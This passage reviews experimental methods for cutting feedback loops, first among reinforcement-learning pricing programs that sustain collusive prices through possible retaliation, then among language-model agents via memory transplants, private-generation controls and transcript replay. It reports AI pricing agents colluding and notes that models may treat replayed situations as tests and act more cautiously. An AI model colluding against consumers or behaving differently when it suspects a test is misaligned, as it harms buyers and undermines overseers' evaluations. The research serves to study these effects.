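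Calvano and colleagues had already re-paired their programs, but let them keep learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Both experiments found that coordination is specific to a particular pair, but the frozen version could not have shown the recovery. The recovery matters for any policy of breaking up pairs of pricing programs, because doing so may lower prices only temporarily if firms let the programs keep learning.

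Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also describe an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which each program could observe only its own last price, and high prices still carried over to new partners. Without seeing their rivals' prices, the programs could not retaliate, so high prices do not always need retaliation. But changing what a program observes also changes what it can learn, and programs that can see their rivals' prices may keep prices high by a different mechanism.

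In *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025) used programs with neural networks instead of tables. They froze randomly chosen pairs and ran them for 50,000 steps in a market they had not seen before. The comparison group started from scratch and learned throughout its run. The two groups differed in learning, partners and market conditions, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. In a separate test with a forced price change, Tinoco and colleagues found no robust punishment, although profits stayed above the competitive level.

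### Exploration and the missing learner

Zhang and Zhao ran the same frozen tables with random moves 0, 1 and 5 per cent of the time to check whether switching off exploration along with learning affects the result. For cooperators trained with random defectors, the clustering index was 24.4, 24.6 and 24.0 respectively, so exploration made almost no difference.

In the pricing experiments, exploration has nearly stopped by the end of training. At the settings that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, a program chooses at random with probability e^(−0.000004t) in period t, which is 1.8 per cent after 1 million periods and 0.03 per cent after 2 million. A freeze therefore removes little exploration at the end of training, but would remove a great deal early on. To stop only the learning, an experimenter can keep exploration at its rate just before the freeze.

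Training also takes so long that firms may never reach the stage that the frozen policies describe. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. Behaviour that is stable after a million periods may therefore differ from what the programs do while a firm is using them.

Freezing poses a deeper problem for the debate about punishment, because deterrence works by changing what a program chooses. A program that is still learning becomes less likely to undercut after a costly price war, but a frozen program's choices stay the same however much it loses. The forced-cut experiment can show that the interaction loop restores high prices, and the profit calculation can show whether a price cut would be profitable, but in neither can losses from a price war discourage a program from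 cutting its price.

Changing the reward during training comes closer to testing deterrence. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, accept the punishment interpretation as an "empirically motivated modeling assumption". They penalised programs for acting differently after a rival had cheated than after it had cooperated, and collusion fell substantially, as one would expect if retaliation had helped to keep prices high. But their method also nudges the programs' learning towards the competitive outcome, which could lower prices without affecting retaliation. Testing the penalty without this nudge would make the result easier to interpret. The penalty also applies to more than deliberate punishment, because even a program with a random table would respond differently to different prices.

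Another option is to let one program learn and explore again while its original partner stays frozen. If the learner finds a series of price cuts that raises its profit and keeps using it, the partner's fixed responses did not deter a program that explores, and the high prices had depended on neither program looking further. If the learner tries many cuts and still goes back to the high price, the responses deter it in practice, even though a better plan exists. The experimenter would need to allow plenty of exploration, because a learner that rarely tries two or three unusual prices in a row could miss a profitable plan, as it did in training.

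## Cutting the loop among language-model agents

Freezing a pricing program's table stops the program from adapting. The nearest equivalent of that table in a language model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most groups of language-model agents already run with fixed weights, so freezing them does not cut any feedback loop.

Language-model agents can adapt through text. A model's next reply depends on everything in its prompt, which can include the conversation so far, notes the agent has saved to memory, and files that other agents edit. If agent B refuses a request from agent A and A records the refusal, A may never ask again. The outcome has changed A's later behaviour, as it would in Q-learning, but the change is stored in A's notes. To freeze A, the experimenter has to control what enters its prompt, for example by making A's memory read-only and restoring the same conversation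 history before every turn.

### Moving one agent's memory into another

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, let 50 agents communicate freely through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. Each agent had a fixed persona prompt describing its character and a memory that it wrote itself. The weights never changed, but in all ten runs the agents contacted one another widely at first and then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. After seven hours of unbroken contact, a pair had about a 90 per cent chance of staying in contact for the next hour. Memories of earlier exchanges may have strengthened these pairs, but the chance could also be high because compatible pairs were more likely to last that long.

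To test what the accumulated text controls, the researchers restarted a saved world three times and ran each restart for 24 hours. One restart, with nothing changed, served as a sham cut. In each of the other two, one of a pair of agents received the other's memory and conversation history but kept its own persona prompt. One agent in the pair was ordinary, and the other had a strongly authoritarian persona and had stopped acting by the time the world was saved.

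| Persona prompt | Memory and conversation history | Actions | Items read | Similarity to authoritarian agent's reasoning | Similarity to ordinary agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own | 49 | 52 | 0.01 | – |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian agent's | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Authoritarian | Its own | 0 | 0 | – | 0.01 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary agent's | 4 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

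(The last two columns compare the words each agent used in its written reasoning with those the two agents used in the unchanged restart.)

The ordinary agent's silence after the transplant is weak evidence by itself, because the transplant might have silenced the agent merely by confusing it. Its reasoning is better evidence, because in all 45 turns the wording was closer to the authoritarian agent's than to its own in the unchanged restart. The reverse transplant gave the same result in 43 of 43 turns, and an agent that had fallen silent began to act again. The persona may still have mattered, since agents with the same memory took 49 actions under one persona and 4 under the other, but with one restart per condition, that difference could also be chance.

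An agent's past can also persist in the list of accounts it follows. When the researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, they left these lists unchanged. Leonard's regular partner, Mary, sent his account 574 messages in the unchanged restart. After the swap she sent it none and began writing to Jacquelynn's account, which now carried Leonard's memory. But Leonard's account still sent Mary 272 messages, because it still followed her on the public feed and kept answering her posts. A cut that covers only an agent's own text can miss such a record and leave part of the loop closed.

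Those live swaps moved memory and conversation history together. Alisch and colleagues also swapped memory alone and tested copies of the agents outside the running world. On these tests, ordinary agents averaged 0.19 and the authoritarian agent averaged 0.90. Ordinary agents with the authoritarian memory averaged 0.60, and the authoritarian persona with ordinary memories averaged 0.57. Memory and persona therefore each moved scores a little over halfway from the ordinary average to the authoritarian one, at least for this one authoritarian agent and model.

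A memory transplant helps locate what controls an agent's behaviour, but it does not cut the loop, because the agent keeps reading and adding to its new memory. To test whether memory sustains a lasting pairing between two agents, an experimenter could restore both agents' memories and histories to the same snapshot before every turn. However, the agents may then repeat themselves because they cannot see what they have just said.

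### Private generation as a control

When agents talk to one another, they produce a lot of text that enters their memories. A group that talks therefore differs from one that does nothing in both social interaction and the amount of text in memory. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) added a condition that separates the two.

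Eight copies of one model were asked to divide a budget, either for community grants (a scenario called Greenfield) or for a company's adoption of AI (Riverton). Half the copies received one private briefing and half received another. In the conversation condition, the agents formed two separate groups and talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Each round had four conversations of six messages, for a total of 720 messages. In the private condition, each agent instead wrote three passages of reasoning per round, also 720 in total, and was instructed not to address or imagine anyone else. A third set of agents received only the briefings.

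Before and after, every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The researchers measured drift by adding up the changes in the five trait scores, which range from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Drift, Greenfield | Drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Private generation | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Briefing only | 5 | 0.762 | 0.713 |

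Private generation reproduced about three quarters of the extra drift seen after conversation (0.69 of 0.92 points in Greenfield and 0.71 of 0.91 in Riverton). Zheng and colleagues attribute the extra drift to interaction, though they acknowledge that private generation reproduces part of it. The difference between conversation and private generation was not statistically significant in either scenario (p = 0.14 and 0.39), but with so few runs, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

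Some of the drift is noise, because the agents answered the questionnaire at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model choose its words partly at random. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire at temperature 0, drift in the briefing-only agents fell to zero, and the gap between them and the conversation agents grew to 1.23 and 1.09 points. Doing the same for the private-generation agents would test more precisely whether a partner adds to the drift.

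Interaction had a clearer effect on the agents' wording, measured by how much more vocabulary they shared with their own group than with the other one. In Greenfield this difference rose from 0.059 to 0.087 between rounds 5 and 30 when agents talked, but stayed at about 0.025 when they wrote privately. Conversation therefore seems to make agents sound alike, while most of the personality drift may need only a long history of text.

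Private generation cuts the loop through other agents but leaves each agent reading its own earlier output. Like a constant message, it also removes the information a partner would supply. A yoked control would keep that information by giving each agent messages from another run. The comparison also needs to match message length. Zheng and colleagues matched the number of model calls but had no record of how much text the conversations contained.

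### How much an unchanged replay varies

Restarting a group of agents from a saved point gives every run the same past, which should allow a close comparison, but the runs still diverge, even at temperature 0. At that setting a model is supposed to pick the most probable next word every time, but small numerical differences in how a server processes requests can decide a near tie between words. One different word then changes the rest of the reply, and the other agents respond to the changed reply.

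Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, measured this variation in Werewolf, a game in which seven players with hidden roles talk, vote someone out and act secretly at night. They saved the state of 30 games at the start of each day, then replayed each day with one player's messages in simpler, richer or more polite language. They used automatic checks to try to keep the content the same. All players responded live, so the loop stayed closed and the new wording acted as a small test signal.

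They also replayed the same days with no change. In one set of these control replays, 14.2 per cent of the other players' votes differed from the original game, and in another set 16.0 per cent did. Between 9 and 10 per cent of night actions also differed. When the chosen player used simpler language, about 16.3 per cent of votes differed, only 2.1 percentage points more than in the matching control (95 per cent interval −0.7 to 4.8). Without the control, an experimenter might have attributed all of the changed votes to the wording.

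Across 4,335 replays, no effect of wording on votes or night actions remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Detecting a two-point change at twice its standard error would take roughly 2,550 independent votes in each condition, and votes in the same game are not independent. Li and colleagues reduced the noise by reusing the same stored replies in every replay until the chosen player's first altered message, so the runs could differ only from that message on.

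Noise can also make an intervention appear to fix or cause a failure. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents on web tasks at temperature 0. They took 54 runs that had succeeded and repeated each one three times with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Success was rare in the original runs, so some of those 54 had probably been lucky. Restarting failed runs up to three times with no guidance produced a success in 6.9 per cent of cases. If an experimenter cuts a loop, runs the group once and sees the behaviour disappear, that is therefore only weak evidence that the loop caused the behaviour.

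Same-seed replay is rarely possible with a model that runs on someone else's server. A practical substitute is to restart many times from the same point, with and without the feedback loop cut, and compare the two distributions of outcomes.

### Standard messages in recorded games

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents choose A or B in ten rounds of a simple game. In some games, each agent could first send the other a non-binding, one-sentence message. Across four small models, these messages reduced the average rate at which agents switched between A and B from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent.

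The researchers then went back to recorded games and changed only the text just before each choice. They read off the model's probability of choosing A but did not let that choice affect later rounds, which makes the test open-loop. If the probability is p in one round and p′ in the next, the chance that the two choices differ is

E = p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′

With p and p′ both at 0.9, E is 0.18. If p′ falls to 0.1, E rises to 0.82.

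For a model called Granite, deleting the partner's latest message changed E by less than one percentage point, although messages had reduced switching by 73.5 points in live play. These results are compatible because the earlier messages were still in the recorded history and had already influenced the actions in it. An experimenter who removed only the latest message might wrongly conclude that the partner's messages don't affect Granite. Deleting all the messages would create a different problem, because the history would then contain actions the model might not have taken without them.

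Another test set the partner's last action to A or B and inserted a standard message in which the partner promised to seek either mutual benefit or its own highest score. The effect of the message depended on the action before it. In the model Gemma, the selfish message raised E by 11.9 points compared with the cooperative one after A, but lowered it by 24.3 points after B. One possible reason is that a message disrupts the model's behavior when it does not fit the partner's last action, although A does not mean quite the same thing in all four games. Replays can easily create such mismatches between messages and events.

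### What a replayed transcript disturbs

Lorè and colleagues tested an extreme case of a reply that ignores what was said. They presented irrelevant text, beginning "The sky is blue", as the partner's message. This raised E in all four models, by 0.5 to 10.9 points compared with no message. When they labelled the same text as unrelated, three of the models became less likely to switch than with no message. The harm therefore came largely from presenting the text as a reply. Recorded replies are usually less absurd, but they can also ignore what the agent said, and a change in the agent's behaviour may then be a reaction to that.

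A replay can also show an agent as having done things it did not do. In the test with standard messages, the prompt always showed that the agent had just chosen A. In the live games with messages, agents chose A 82 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the game, so if the replayed games were typical, the prompt was false in roughly 10 to 18 per cent of rounds. Inserted sentences raise the same difficulty, because a model tends to continue in the same manner as any text that appears under its name. An experimenter who can read a model's word probabilities can check how likely the model was to write the words attributed to it, and discard the least plausible histories.

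Oddities like these may also lead the model to treat the situation as a test. It might then become more cautious, or follow the experimenter's apparent wishes, in the replayed condition but not in the live one. Test materials that appeared in the model's training data carry a similar risk in both conditions, and Zheng and colleagues note that this may be true of personality questionnaires. Counting remarks about tests in the agents' written reasoning is only a partial check, because a model can treat the situation as a test without writing that down.

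### Replaying the opening or replaying the partners

Replaying only the start of a transcript avoids most of these problems. Luan and colleagues built software that records every request a group of agents makes to a model or an outside tool, along with the result. To replay a run, the software restarts the agents and compares each new request with the recorded one. It returns the recorded result if the two match and stops if they differ. It switches to live replies at a point the experimenter chooses.

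With this method, 80.8 per cent of replays reproduced the original failure, compared with 68.0 per cent of complete reruns. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the tool replayed two or three steps and 26 points when it replayed nine or more. Everything after the replayed steps could still vary. In one task, three replays with identical openings produced three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because it had received too many requests.

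Replaying a partner's messages for the whole run cuts the loop, because nothing the live agent outputs can change the messages it receives. If only a prefix is replayed, all the agents respond to one another after the switch to live generation, so the loop stays closed.

Suppose five agents, A to E, discuss whether to buy from supplier North or supplier South. They speak in alphabetical order for three rounds, for a total of 15 messages, and in the recorded discussion all five settle on North. The experimenter wants to know whether the others' replies keep E in agreement, and applies a disturbance after message 5 by telling only E that South has cut its prices.

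With prefix replay, messages 1 to 5 come from the recording and the rest are live. E mentions the price cut in message 10, and A can reply in message 11 that South's new price excludes delivery. With the partners replayed throughout, messages 6 to 9 and 11 to 14 also come from the recording. E still mentions the price cut, but A's recorded message 11 agrees with E about a warranty that E has not brought up. The matching rule would have stopped the replay here because A's prompt now contains a remark that was not in the recording, so the experimenter has to override that rule to cut the loop.

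Imagine 100 runs in each condition, with these percentages of runs ending with E in favour of North:

| Messages from A to D after message 5 | E hears nothing new | E hears of the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 90 | 75 |
| Recorded in the original discussion | 85 | 35 |
| Recorded in another discussion where E heard of the price cut | Not run | 65 |

The news causes a drop of 15 points when the partners are live and 50 when they are replayed from the original recording. This difference can't all be credited to live feedback, because the original recording contains no arguments about the price cut. The recording used in the last row contains such arguments, though they answer a different E. Of the 40-point gap between 75 and 35, 30 points come from hearing relevant arguments and only 10 from replies to what this E said. Those 10 points are about 1.6 times their standard error, so the experimenter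 would need more runs before claiming that live replies matter. The fall from 90 to 85 without any news could be noise or a side effect of the replay, since E's words vary from run to run and the recorded replies soon stop fitting them.

Shared files need separate handling in both designs. If B saved a price comparison during the opening round, a replay returns the recorded message that the save succeeded but does not create the file. Live agents that later try to open the file will fail for a reason unrelated to the loop. Luan and colleagues therefore require the experimenter to reset or restore any outside records that the live part depends on. In this example, the experimenter would copy the shared folder after message 5 and restore that copy before every run.
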